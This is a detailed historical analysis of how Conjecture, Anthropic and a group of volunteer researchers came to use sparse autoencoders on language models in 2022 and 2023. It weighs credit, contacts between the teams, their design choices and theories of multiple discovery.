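Sharkey, Braun and Millidge began *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* by thanking four people for comments, starting with Trenton Bricken. In their appendix on noisy inputs, they tested an idea from a 2022 paper on which Bricken was first author. He was later first author of Anthropic's paper too, so a reader could easily infer from the thanks that Anthropic saw Conjecture's results before anyone else did.

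The dates don't support that reading. In his 2023 CV, Trenton Bricken describes himself as a Harvard doctoral student who was a visiting researcher at the Redwood institute for theoretical neuroscience in Berkeley from September 2022 to January 2023. (Redwood Research, which reproduced parts of *Toy Models*, is a different organisation.) In January 2023 he became a resident on Anthropic's mechanistic interpretability team, where his task was "disentangling superposition using sparse coding". He doesn't say when Anthropic offered him the post, so he may or may not have expected to work there when he read the draft. He already knew Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the draft and had helped to supervise a reinforcement learning project of his in 2020.

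Bricken and colleagues credit him with first implementing sparse autoencoders and arguing for them within the team. If he did so as a member of the team, the same dates place Anthropic's first sparse autoencoder between January and 24 May 2023, the day Henighan and Olah wrote about how fragile the method was. That would put it after Conjecture's report, which he had read in draft. This is the strongest evidence that Conjecture's work influenced Anthropic's.

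Bricken could have reached the idea without Conjecture. At Berkeley he worked with Bruno Olshausen, who had published the sparse coding loss with Field in 1996 and was a co-author of the paper on noise. The networks in that paper were already close to sparse autoencoders. According to Bricken's dissertation, they learned to restore colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and their 10,000 hidden units were more than three times the 3,072 numbers in each photograph. The more noise the researchers added, the fewer units were active. Someone who had built these networks and then read *Toy Models* would have needed only to replace the photographs with a language model's activations and the noise with an L1 penalty.

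In the dissertation's abstract, Bricken presents the Anthropic paper as the last step in a single research programme on sparsity, after work on a theory of human memory, learning without forgetting, and noise. The abstract gives no more direct account of where the idea came from, and it doesn't mention Conjecture. But a dissertation's chapters have to look like one argument, so the abstract is weak evidence of what prompted him in early 2023.

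Olshausen connects more of this history than anyone else. He co-wrote the 1996 and 1997 papers on vision, the 2019 paper on word vectors, Yun and colleagues' study of BERT, and the paper on noise. Bricken and colleagues thanked him for comments in October 2023. Through him and Bricken, Anthropic had a link to sparse coding research independent of Conjecture.

### Contacts in May and June 2023

By 24 May 2023 the Anthropic team had read Conjecture's report closely. Its notes from that day cited the report for its ways of choosing a dictionary's size, used Conjecture's MMCS to check solutions on synthetic data, and listed the report among notable work by other groups. Henighan and Olah wrote that they were leaning towards the kind of sparse autoencoder that Sharkey and colleagues had explored. The team thanked Sharkey and colleagues for "helpful comments", so the two groups had also talked.

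Elhage and colleagues had proposed searching for an overcomplete basis in September 2022, three months before Conjecture's report. Anthropic's May notes describe the current work as a continuation of that proposal, which Sharkey and colleagues had "also" investigated, so they don't show that the report led Anthropic to dictionary learning. The team hadn't settled on the autoencoder either, and ran the synthetic experiments in the notes with an older iterative algorithm. By then, Anthropic had demonstrably taken only a way of scoring dictionaries from Conjecture.

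On 2 June, when Cunningham and Smith posted their replication of Conjecture's work on artificial data, they mentioned that Bricken had also done a replication at Anthropic. If Bricken's experiment was indeed a replication, at least one of Anthropic's experiments with sparse autoencoders was a direct response to Conjecture's. This evidence is second-hand, however, and the account of earlier work in *Towards Monosemanticity* includes replications by Cunningham and Smith and by Huben but not Bricken's.

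The June post is also evidence that news travelled the other way, since the volunteers knew at the start of their project that someone at Anthropic was working with the same method. They had found Conjecture's report before that. The reference list of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* gives 10 May 2023 as the day they consulted it, about three weeks before their first post.

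### Comments on each other's drafts

Cunningham and colleagues thanked Adam Jermyn for feedback on earlier versions of their paper. Jermyn was a core contributor to the Anthropic study by Bricken and colleagues and the person who rated its features by hand, so he had read a draft of the Cunningham paper before either paper appeared. Bricken and colleagues in turn thanked Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Ewart for "detailed comments and feedback", and had shown preliminary results to several outside researchers before publication.

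The Anthropic team thanked Sharkey and his co-authors in May and credited them at some length in the October paper, but he isn't in that paper's list of commenters. There is no stated reason for the omission, which shows only that he is not known to have commented on the draft.

Both papers also thank three expert readers from OpenAI, Steven Bills, William Saunders and Daniel Mossing, who had helped create the automated scoring method that both groups used as one of their main tools.

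Comments on a late draft can change how a group describes its results, or which checks it adds, more easily than how it trained its models. The September paper supports this, because Cunningham and colleagues still had no solution to dead features in MLP layers a few weeks before Anthropic published a remedy. If Anthropic had been giving the volunteers detailed technical advice, their work on dead features should have shown signs of it, but it didn't.

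The teams were no longer separate by May 2024, when Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, with Cunningham as a co-author.

### Anthropic's account

In the introduction to *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues mentioned interim reports by other groups that had "independently investigated" sparse autoencoders in response to *Toy Models*. In the discussion of related work, they wrote that *Toy Models* had advocated dictionary learning and that this had motivated a parallel investigation by Cunningham and colleagues.

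Cunningham and colleagues instead wrote that Conjecture's report had motivated their work and that they were building on it. Both statements can be true if *Toy Models* prompted Conjecture's work and Conjecture's work prompted that of Cunningham and colleagues, but in that case Bricken and colleagues left out Conjecture's part. "Advocated" is also a little strong for *Toy Models*, which presented dictionary learning as one of three approaches and did not choose between them.

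"Independently" is accurate if it means independent of Anthropic's unpublished experiments. Conjecture's team had no known access to those, and its only link to Anthropic was a commenter who had not yet joined the company. The word fits the volunteers slightly less well, since they knew about Bricken's replication from the beginning of June. It can't mean that the reports were independent of one another. Bricken and colleagues never claimed that their work was independent of Conjecture's. They called their autoencoder "similar to" Conjecture's, which leaves open why the two were similar, whereas the volunteers wrote that they were "building on" Conjecture's work.

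They also placed Conjecture's report among the interim reports that led to the September paper, as if a single group had written all of them. One reason to group them is that Sharkey led the first project and supervised the later one. Grouped this way, there were two lines of work in 2023, Anthropic's and Sharkey's, instead of three. But different people ran the experiments in Sharkey's two projects, and the organisations, code and language models were also different.

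The Anthropic paper also contains factual errors about the report. Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey and colleagues had worked on a one-layer transformer and had identified a large, overcomplete basis of features. The transformer had six layers, and Conjecture's team had not claimed to have identified the model's features. The mistake about layers may have arisen because the team trained its autoencoders on one layer at a time and put the plots for a single layer in the main text. It could lead a reader to think that Anthropic borrowed its one-layer setting from Conjecture, but Anthropic had been studying one-layer transformers since before *Toy Models*.

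In the same passage, Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey and colleagues with the early focus on sparse autoencoders. They also described the summer's forum posts individually, though the September paper already covered much of the same material.

### Huben's and Sharkey's accounts

On 7 October 2023, three days after Anthropic's paper appeared, Huben posted *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). He wrote that both teams had followed the lead of Conjecture's report, but that he didn't know "how directly Anthropic was inspired by that post". He had feedback from Smith and Ewart but had not asked Anthropic to check his account, and he warned readers that he might have misrepresented its work.

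Huben also believed that the two teams had been "pleasantly surprised" to find they were working along similar lines. This is hard to reconcile with the post of 2 June, in which two of his co-authors mentioned Bricken's replication. The surprise may have come earlier in the spring, or it may have been about how far Anthropic had taken the method on a language model. Huben joined after the project began, so he may also have been repeating what others had told him. A reader replied that the similarity of the two papers showed that this was a period of multiple discovery, although Huben had named the common source in his opening remarks.

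In a retrospective review of his own report on LessWrong, Sharkey called the two 2023 papers "parallel works" and wrote that both had used the method in his post or a slight modification of it. He evidently meant parallel to each other, since he placed both after his own. He had supervised one of them, so he was in a position to know that it built on his report. His only evidence that Anthropic's paper did too was that it came later and used a similar method.

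Another reviewer of the same post had the order of events backwards and, judging by Sharkey's reply, had described the earlier work as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Sharkey objected that, given their timing and contents, neither his report nor the paper by Cunningham and colleagues could reasonably be called a reproduction. The reviewer apologised for confusing the chronology, and the corrected review calls the Conjecture report an early paper that Anthropic "then built on". Anthropic did not describe the relationship in either of these ways.

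All three accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. Bricken and colleagues trace the work to Anthropic's own *Toy Models*, while Huben and Sharkey trace it to Conjecture's report, on which their own project was based. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Conjecture wrote its report in response to *Toy Models* and said so in the first lines. They don't settle how much the report changed what Anthropic did. Bricken's review of a draft and Anthropic's use of the MMCS suggest that it had some effect, but Anthropic's own proposal of dictionary learning in 2022 suggests that it was not the only cause.

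### The three autoencoders compared

If one group had copied another's method, its choices of design might give it away. The main ones were these:

| | Conjecture's report, December 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Own model, 6 layers | Pythia, 6 and 24 layers | Own model, 1 layer |
| Activations | MLP layers | Mainly the residual stream | MLP layer |
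| Encoder and decoder weights | Separate | Tied | Separate |
| Biases | Encoder only | Encoder only | Encoder, plus a shared bias subtracted from the input and added to the output |
| L1 penalty | Divided by the number of hidden units | Not divided | Not divided |
| Training data | About 15 million activations | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Dead neurons | Counted, as a guide to dictionary size | Left alone | Restarted four times during training |
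| Scoring | MMCS with known features or between dictionaries | OpenAI's automated method, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Ratings by a person, and a variation on OpenAI's method with Claude 2 |

Both 2023 designs share only part of Conjecture's 2022 design. The volunteers kept its biases but changed its weights, while Anthropic's design has the same separate weights but different biases.

The two 2023 teams also spent their effort differently. Huben estimated that Anthropic's language model had about 13 million parameters, but that all except about 200,000 of them were in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The smaller figure is easy to check roughly from the paper's dimensions. The MLP layer has two matrices of 128 by 512 numbers, or about 131,000 in all, and a standard attention part has four of 128 by 128, or about 66,000. By the same measure the two Pythia models have 19 million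 and 300 million parameters. The volunteers therefore studied models roughly 100 and 1,500 times larger, while Anthropic trained on at least 160 times as many activations. (Huben gives 10 million activations as his own team's figure, which is within the range stated in the paper.)

### Tied or separate weights

The clearest disagreement over design was whether a feature should have one direction or two. In the comments on Huben's post, a reader asked which was better, and the volunteers gave different answers.

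Ewart reported that Cunningham thought tied weights were closer to how an MLP layer might use a feature, by taking a simple dot product with its direction. Ewart was not convinced, because with separate weights a hidden unit can compute its dot product with feature A minus its dot product with feature B. This tilts the encoder's direction away from B, and could remove noise when A and B never occur together but have overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues had found the same kind of tilt in their trained encoders. But Ewart didn't think a more powerful encoder was always better. He noted that Anthropic had got worse results from FISTA, the search algorithm that Yun and colleagues used on BERT, even though it achieved a lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity.

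Huben argued that tied weights make it clearer what removing a feature means. Suppose a hidden unit has a value of 5 on some activation. If its direction X has length one and the autoencoder uses X both to detect the feature and to rebuild the activation, subtracting 5X brings the unit's value to exactly zero and removes exactly what the unit had contributed to the reconstruction. The only remaining concern is interference from other features. If the autoencoder instead detects the feature along X but rebuilds it along a different direction Y, subtracting 5X from the activation removes 5Y from the reconstruction, so the two changes no longer match. The experimenter then has to choose which direction to remove, and the choice can affect the result.

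Huben wished the question could be settled by checking which design gave more interpretable features, but he thought the existing measures were too coarse and unreliable. So the teams had no agreed test that would have pushed either towards the other's choice. Their different choices are what one would expect from teams that tuned the same basic method separately.

### Which similarities are evidence of copying

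Most of what the three autoencoders have in common isn't evidence of copying, because groups working alone could easily have made the same choices. The loss, the non-negative weights and the sparse autoencoder itself all predate 2022, and the dictionary's directions must have a fixed length for the penalty to work. All three groups used Adam, a common default optimizer, and text from the Pile, a public dataset. Bricken and colleagues said they chose the Pile over Anthropic's internal data to make their experiments easier to reproduce.

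Anthropic's and Conjecture's autoencoders both use separate encoder and decoder weights, but this is no better as evidence that one group built on the other's work. A programmer who writes the encoder and decoder as two layers gets separate weights by default, and Bricken and colleagues gave their own reason for keeping the weights separate.

The automated scores do show common descent, but from OpenAI's method.

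The division of the L1 penalty by the number of hidden units is much better evidence of copying. It was a mistake that nothing in the mathematics calls for, and the volunteers' first replications contained it. Two groups can easily make the same correct choice independently, but they are less likely to make the same mistake. The copying was open, because the posts were replications.

Anthropic's published loss doesn't contain the division, but this is only weak evidence that Anthropic worked independently of Conjecture. Conjecture had not released its code, so Anthropic would have written its own in any case, and a team that read the report for its main idea could have used the ordinary form of the penalty without noticing the difference. The one item Anthropic can be shown to have borrowed is the MMCS, which the May notes credit to Sharkey and colleagues.

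The distinctive parts of Anthropic's recipe, the shared bias and the restarting of dead neurons, appear in neither Conjecture's report nor the September paper. The shared bias goes back to Marius Hobbhahn's observations. The Anthropic team devised the restarting itself, and compared what it learned about why neurons die with an earlier paper by Bricken. The design evidence therefore suggests that the groups worked from a common idea but did their engineering separately. It can't show who gave Anthropic the idea, because the idea was too ordinary to trace to a particular source.

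Huben suggested that the two papers served as a form of replication. They did in the sense that both found interpretable features despite using different code, language models, layers and amounts of data, so one team's programming error can't explain both results. But both teams used a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, so any artifact of that combination, such as the systematic underestimation of feature strengths, would appear in both.

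### How later papers assign the credit

Heap and colleagues divided the credit most carefully in their 2025 paper on untrained transformers. They cited Elhage, Sharkey, Cunningham, Bricken and their colleagues, in order of date, for the use of sparse autoencoders in interpretability, and work from 2006, 2011 and 2014 for the technique itself. They cited the two 2023 papers for the claim that the features are interpretable, but left out the 2022 report by Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, which had shown no individual features. They also took their method for generating artificial data from that report, so part of it was still in use more than two years later.

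Other papers from 2025 and 2026 vary in whom they cite. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites the Conjecture report, the volunteers' paper and earlier work by Olshausen and Field. *SplInterp* (2025), which studies sparse autoencoders mathematically, cites the volunteers' paper, Olshausen and Field's 1996 article and a 2014 paper on autoencoders that keep a fixed number of units active. The first four references in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) are, in order, *Toy Models*, OpenAI's automated scoring, the volunteers' paper and Anthropic's. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) lists the volunteers' paper first and Conjecture's report seventh in its references. No settled convention credits the method to Anthropic or to anyone else.

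Some of the variation comes from bibliographic accidents. The order of names changed between the preprint of the September paper and the conference version, so the same work appears as "Cunningham et al." in one reference list and "Huben et al." in another, and a reader could mistake it for two papers. Cunningham and colleagues dated the Conjecture report to 2023, but Conjecture posted it on 13 December 2022, nine months before their own paper. The 2026 paper on masked regularization lists a "Rohin Sharkey" and a "Chris Riggs" as coauthors of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' work on gated autoencoders. Neither person wrote it, and the surnames appear to come from the volunteers' paper.

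Outside the literature, Sharkey tends to get the credit for an early start. Daniel Filan introduced him as "most well-known for his early work on sparse autoencoders" in a June 2025 interview for AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. By then Sharkey had co-written *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*, and the interview, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, was about a different method, which takes apart a network's parameters instead of its activations.

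## Why several groups reached the method within a year

Contact between the groups explains how word of sparse autoencoders spread, but not why so many people were ready to act on it at about the same time. Sociologists have studied near-simultaneous discoveries for a century and call them "multiple discovery." A reader of Huben's October 2023 post applied that term to the two autumn papers.

### The theory of multiple discovery

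In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, for instance, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at nearly the same time. Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. He added that the idea's own history confirmed it, since writers as different as Macaulay, Engels and Einstein had all arrived at it.

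Merton made a bolder claim in 1961, proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made only once are the ones that need a special explanation, according to the summary in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. The historian John Hedley Brooke writes in the *London Review of Books* that Merton explained the apparent exceptions by arguing that somebody had made the discovery first and forestalled the rest. Merton took scientists' anxiety about priority as a sign that rivals were usually close behind.

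The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a model in 1963 that needs no inevitability. Picture a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded people, each of whom reaches up and grabs one apple at random. A given person misses a given apple with probability 0.999, so the probability that everyone misses it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. The same reasoning gives the other cases:

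| People holding the apple | Apples, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

In Price's model, more than one person reaches for about 26 percent of the apples, although nobody coordinated and no apple was riper than another. Another 37 percent stay on the tree. Multiple discoveries are common in this model even though most discoveries are far from certain, so a long list of multiples can't show that discoveries are inevitable. Historians can't check the 37 percent, because nobody can list the discoveries that no one made. Merton conceded that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

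Lists of famous cases also don't show how common multiples are. The newsletter New Things Under the Sun collects attempts to measure this in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, about 2.5 percent of projects are anticipated before they are finished. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a confidential database before publication, found 2.9 percent. At about that rate, the chance that two other groups would independently duplicate a project is roughly one in 3,000. Duplication is more common for ideas that people know will be important, so the figure for sparse autoencoders should be higher. Even so, three groups in a year would be a surprising coincidence if they had worked separately.

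### Why random picking fits this case badly

Price's model assumes many blindfolded pickers who don't talk to each other. The people who worked on superposition in 2022 and 2023 were few, had read the same paper and talked to each other. Shared influences like these make clusters of attempts more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten teams could take up an idea and that each does so in a given year with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Three or more teams will then take it up in about 7 percent of years. Now suppose that the teams act only when somebody publishes a paper that draws attention to the problem, which happens one year in three, and that each team then independently takes up the idea with probability 0.3. Each team still takes up the idea in 10 percent of years on average, but three or more teams do so in about 21 percent of years. A cluster of attempts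 is therefore better evidence of a common trigger than of independent thought.

Contact can also reduce the number of attempts, because people who hear that somebody has solved a problem usually move on to another. Merton explained discoveries with a single discoverer this way. Conjecture's report had the opposite effect. The researchers had invited others to take the method further, so it would be odd to count the projects that did so as rivals the report had failed to discourage.

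A further objection to calling this a multiple discovery is that many supposed multiples are neither identical nor independent. *Multiple Discovery* (2026), an overview article, defines the discoverers as independent but also stresses that discoveries come out of "an ongoing exchange and communication process" among scientists. The three groups of 2022 and 2023 took part in such an exchange. Their results also differed, from recovering planted features to showing what single features do in a real model. They shared the method, and the question is why all three groups had come to it by 2023.

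### A shared prompt

Much of the record fits the idea that *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, prompted all the attempts. Conjecture's report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, appeared three months later. It mentions that the team had already talked to a couple of other researchers working on the same problem, but doesn't name them. Anthropic's own project also took its question from *Toy Models of Superposition*.

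The blogger credwood is a useful case because there is no sign that credwood had contact with any of the groups. In an undated post, credwood wrote that Anthropic had been "teasing" a line of research on sparse dictionary learning for the past year. The post must predate October 2023 because it describes Anthropic's public results as limited to toy models. Anthropic's hints were enough for credwood to start adapting Yun and colleagues' code to GPT-type models.

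Researchers could reach the method without *Toy Models*, though they had less reason to pursue it. Subramanian and colleagues had trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2017, and Yun and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to BERT eighteen months before *Toy Models* appeared.

Groups interested in superposition tried several different methods, so that interest cannot by itself explain why so many of them arrived at sparse autoencoders. In its notes of May 2023, Anthropic listed recent work on superposition by other groups. Gurnee and colleagues had used sparse probes, small classifiers that read a labelled property from only a few neurons, and found signs that low-level features of language are in superposition. Jermyn and colleagues had tried to encourage monosemantic neurons, Scherlis and colleagues had treated superposition as a problem in constrained optimization, and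 Lindner and colleagues had built a tool that compiles programs into transformers using superposition. Of the groups listed, only Sharkey and colleagues had used sparse autoencoders.

### An old tool ready to hand

One possible reason is that sparse coding was already established, and anyone looking for a way to find more directions than dimensions would soon come across it. Sharkey and colleagues cited work on it from 1996, 2001 and 2003, and chose the autoencoder as one of the simplest and most scalable of the available algorithms. The Anthropic notes describe dictionary learning as a "well-established set of tools" for this problem. This would explain how a small team could go from reading *Toy Models* to a working demonstration in three months.

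Borrowing from another field seems to be a common way for people to have the same idea at once. New Things Under the Sun describes a study of evolutionary medicine by Painter and colleagues. They searched articles from 2007 to 2011 for technical words that were new to the field and that later articles also used. Most of these words stood for concepts that already existed in other fields. Of 3,488 such words, 197, or 5.6 percent, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. The rate of independent borrowing is lower, perhaps 2 to 3 percent, because some of the pairs may come from the same author. The sparse autoencoder also moved from models of vision to the study of language models.

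The availability of sparse coding does not by itself explain the timing. Olshausen and Field published the loss in 1996, 26 years before Conjecture's report, and transformers had been available to analyse since 2017. If availability were the only cause, we would expect attempts scattered over many years, which is roughly what the record before 2022 shows. The cluster of work after September 2022 also depended on a prompt, Toy Models of Superposition, which was published that month.

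The prompt and the tool together nearly explain why people turned to dictionary learning, but they don't explain the choice of an autoencoder as well. With the same prompt, credwood chose Yun and colleagues' search algorithm, and Anthropic's team was still using an iterative method in May 2023. Conjecture's team is the only one known to have gone straight from *Toy Models* to a sparse autoencoder, though Bricken might have done the same if he had not read Conjecture's draft first. The choice of algorithm therefore looks like the least inevitable part of the story, and the part where Conjecture has the best claim to have made a difference.

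### The failure of the alternatives

The groups might also have converged on autoencoders because every other approach had failed. If so, we would expect each group to have tried other approaches first and turned to autoencoders late.

Anthropic's team settled on sparse autoencoders after giving up on its other methods. In May 2023 it wrote that its scattered experiments on real models had convinced it that solutions to superposition "won't be extremely low-hanging fruit" and that it needed a more systematic effort. It published a systematic study five months later.

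Conjecture, by contrast, tried the autoencoder first and then became more interested in models without superposition. In December 2022 it was leaning towards that approach, which Anthropic would declare unworkable by October 2023. The volunteers didn't reach the autoencoder by ruling out alternatives either, since they began by replicating Conjecture's result.

The elimination of other methods therefore explains the work of only one of the three groups, and only its last stage. Anthropic also hasn't published when its team abandoned each method. The team may have dropped some of them because the autoencoders had begun to work, which would reverse cause and effect.

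### New models and automated scores

EleutherAI described its Pythia models in a paper in April 2023, and OpenAI published its automated scoring method on 9 May. If these resources made the work possible, serious attempts should have started after they appeared.

The volunteers' bibliography lists 10 May as the date they consulted Conjecture's report, one day after OpenAI's release. That is weak evidence that the release prompted their project, but their first post already included a plan to use automated scoring. Without the scoring method, they would have had to rely on features that Smith had checked by hand, and their paper would not have had its main comparison.

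This explanation does not fit the other groups, because Conjecture published its report five months before 9 May and Anthropic had started on dictionary learning before that date. Both groups also trained their own transformers.

GPT-2's weights had been public since 2019, and OpenAI scored the neurons of a GPT-2 model. From May 2023, automated interpretability let a volunteer with modest funding measure the interpretability of hundreds of directions instead of arguing from a few examples. It also gave people a new reason to want better units, since most neurons scored badly. Anthropic noted at once that automated interpretability would still need a solution to superposition. It also questioned whether anyone should want the auditing of AI models to depend on trusting an AI model.

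### Plain diffusion

One explanation is that people read about the method and tried it. If so, later groups should cite earlier ones, start after hearing of their work, and reproduce some of its oddities. The volunteers did all three, and even reproduced the misplaced division in the L1 penalty. The Anthropic team fits in part, because Bricken read the draft and the team used Conjecture's MMCS.

The First World War provides a test of how much this sort of contact matters in general. Scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences largely stopped. As New Things Under the Sun recounts, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent, and that the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike with each year of war. If scientists made the same discoveries regardless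 of contact, research on the two sides should have stayed similar. By that standard, the similarity between the papers of September and October 2023 is what one would expect from groups that were in contact.

Diffusion does not easily explain the timing, though. LessWrong lists later posts on that site and the Effective Altruism Forum that link to Conjecture's report. Excluding comments, the list has five posts from before June 2023: two digests of recent posts, a review of progress in AI alignment, a post about memorization, and Conjecture's own update. It has seven from June and July, six of them by the volunteers. By late September, other people were linking to the report in posts on training the autoencoders faster and on interpreting Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

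The method was public for nearly six months before anyone posted an attempt to use it. If reading the report had been enough, someone should have posted results in January or February. Researchers may also have needed automated scoring, public code (which arrived only with the volunteers' first post), or just a few people with a free summer. The list includes only posts that link to the report, so it omits private experiments such as Bricken's.

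Diffusion also can't explain where the idea first came from. For Conjecture's team, the suggestion in *Toy Models* and the old tool are enough to explain it. Diffusion is the main explanation for the volunteers' work, and the scoring method explains their speed. For Anthropic, any of several causes would have been enough: its own 2022 proposal, Bricken's training under Olshausen, the failure of its other methods, or Conjecture's report. The dates can't show which of these led Anthropic to the method.

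### Other attempts of 2023

Several other people made similar attempts, as we would expect if the prompt and the tool were available to everyone. Some were more closely connected to *Toy Models* than others.

Adam Shai's work is the easiest to classify because it replicated Conjecture's experiments. It adds to the evidence that Conjecture's report was spreading and isn't a separate discovery.

In October 2023, the same month as Anthropic's paper, Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman published a method called codebook features. They inserted a bottleneck into each layer of a transformer that replaces the activation with the sum of a few vectors from a large learned list, then continued training the model to adapt it to this restriction. This sum is a sparse code, but the vectors in it have no adjustable strengths, unlike the directions in a sparse autoencoder. Because the method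 also changes the language model itself, it is closer to the attempts to build more readable models than to the search for an overcomplete basis after training. Tamkin and colleagues presented it partly as a way around superposition, the problem Anthropic's paper also addressed, and tested it on a task with many more hidden states than neurons.

Thomas Fel and colleagues started from a different problem, explaining the individual decisions of image classifiers, which researchers had been working on for years before *Toy Models*. They followed a tradition that explains these decisions by human concepts, such as stripes for a zebra. In November 2022, a month before Conjecture's report, they published a method that extracts such concepts by factorizing a network's activations into non-negative parts. In 2023 they argued that the main techniques for extracting concepts from vision models are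 all forms of dictionary learning.

Of all the attempts, Fel and colleagues' work has the best claim to be an independent discovery, because it appeared at about the same time and had a different motive. Whether the method was discovered independently depends on how broadly the discovery is defined. If the discovery is that dictionary learning finds meaningful directions in a neural network, then Fel's group made it too, and so did Yun and colleagues in 2021. If it is that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty splits a language model's activations into more features than they have dimensions, then everyone known to have published it by October 2023 had some link to Conjecture's report.

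### What difference one team made

In his review of Conjecture's report, Sharkey guessed that the report had given Anthropic's research on superposition "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress". One reader of *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* saw a period of multiple discovery and concluded that many teams were racing for easy results, that "no one team is critical", and that slowing research would therefore require stopping all of them.

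Sharkey gave no calculation for his estimate, whose upper end is 40 times its lower end. He was also judging his own work, though the claim is modest for an author to make. Taken literally, it means that without the report, something like Anthropic's paper of 4 October 2023 would have appeared by early February 2024 at the latest. The lower figure is plausible if Bricken would have brought sparse autoencoders to Anthropic anyway, and the upper one if the team would first have spent a few more months on iterative algorithms. Nothing in the published record narrows the range further.

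The estimate doesn't cover the volunteers, for whom the report may have mattered far more. Without it, their project might have started much later or not at all, which would have delayed the public code and the results on Pythia.

Sharkey and the reader largely agree about Conjecture, because a team whose absence would have delayed the work by four months at most isn't critical. The reader's claim is much weaker when applied to Anthropic. Without Anthropic, there would have been no *Towards Monosemanticity* and no *Toy Models*, the paper that Conjecture's team and, through them, the volunteers were responding to. Other people had speculated about superposition before 2022, so somebody might have supplied the argument eventually, but there is no rival paper that did. Calling the work low-hanging fruit is also hindsight, since Anthropic's team had said the opposite in May 2023.

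Base rates lean the same way. New Things Under the Sun calculates that if an idea dropped by its author has a 2 to 3 percent chance of being duplicated each year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody else will have published it after 20 years. The calculation assumes that this yearly chance is constant and the same for all ideas, so it understates the chance of duplication for an idea that several groups were already discussing. It is still a reasonable caution about *Toy Models* itself, before anyone knew that it would matter.

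Merton also rejected the argument that when several people make the same discovery, all but one of them are superfluous. He called it logically airtight but sociologically false. It assumes that one announcement is enough for a discovery to enter science, but many discoveries go unnoticed until somebody makes them again. Yun and colleagues published a paper on dictionary learning in transformers in 2021. Anthropic's notes of May 2023 included it among the progress that other groups had made "in the last few months", though it was more than two years old. That may be loose wording, or the team may have only recently come across the paper. Either way, the paper had not started a wave of similar work, as the 2023 reports did, and each of those reports made the others harder to ignore.

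Merton warned funders who wanted to avoid wasteful duplication that if they cut the number of people working on a problem, a discovery that had looked inevitable might not happen for a long time. The same reasoning applies to anyone who hopes to slow a field down. Stopping a single team after September 2022 would probably have delayed sparse autoencoders by months, because the question was public and the tool was old. Stopping the right team a year earlier might have delayed them much longer, but nobody could have known then which team that was.
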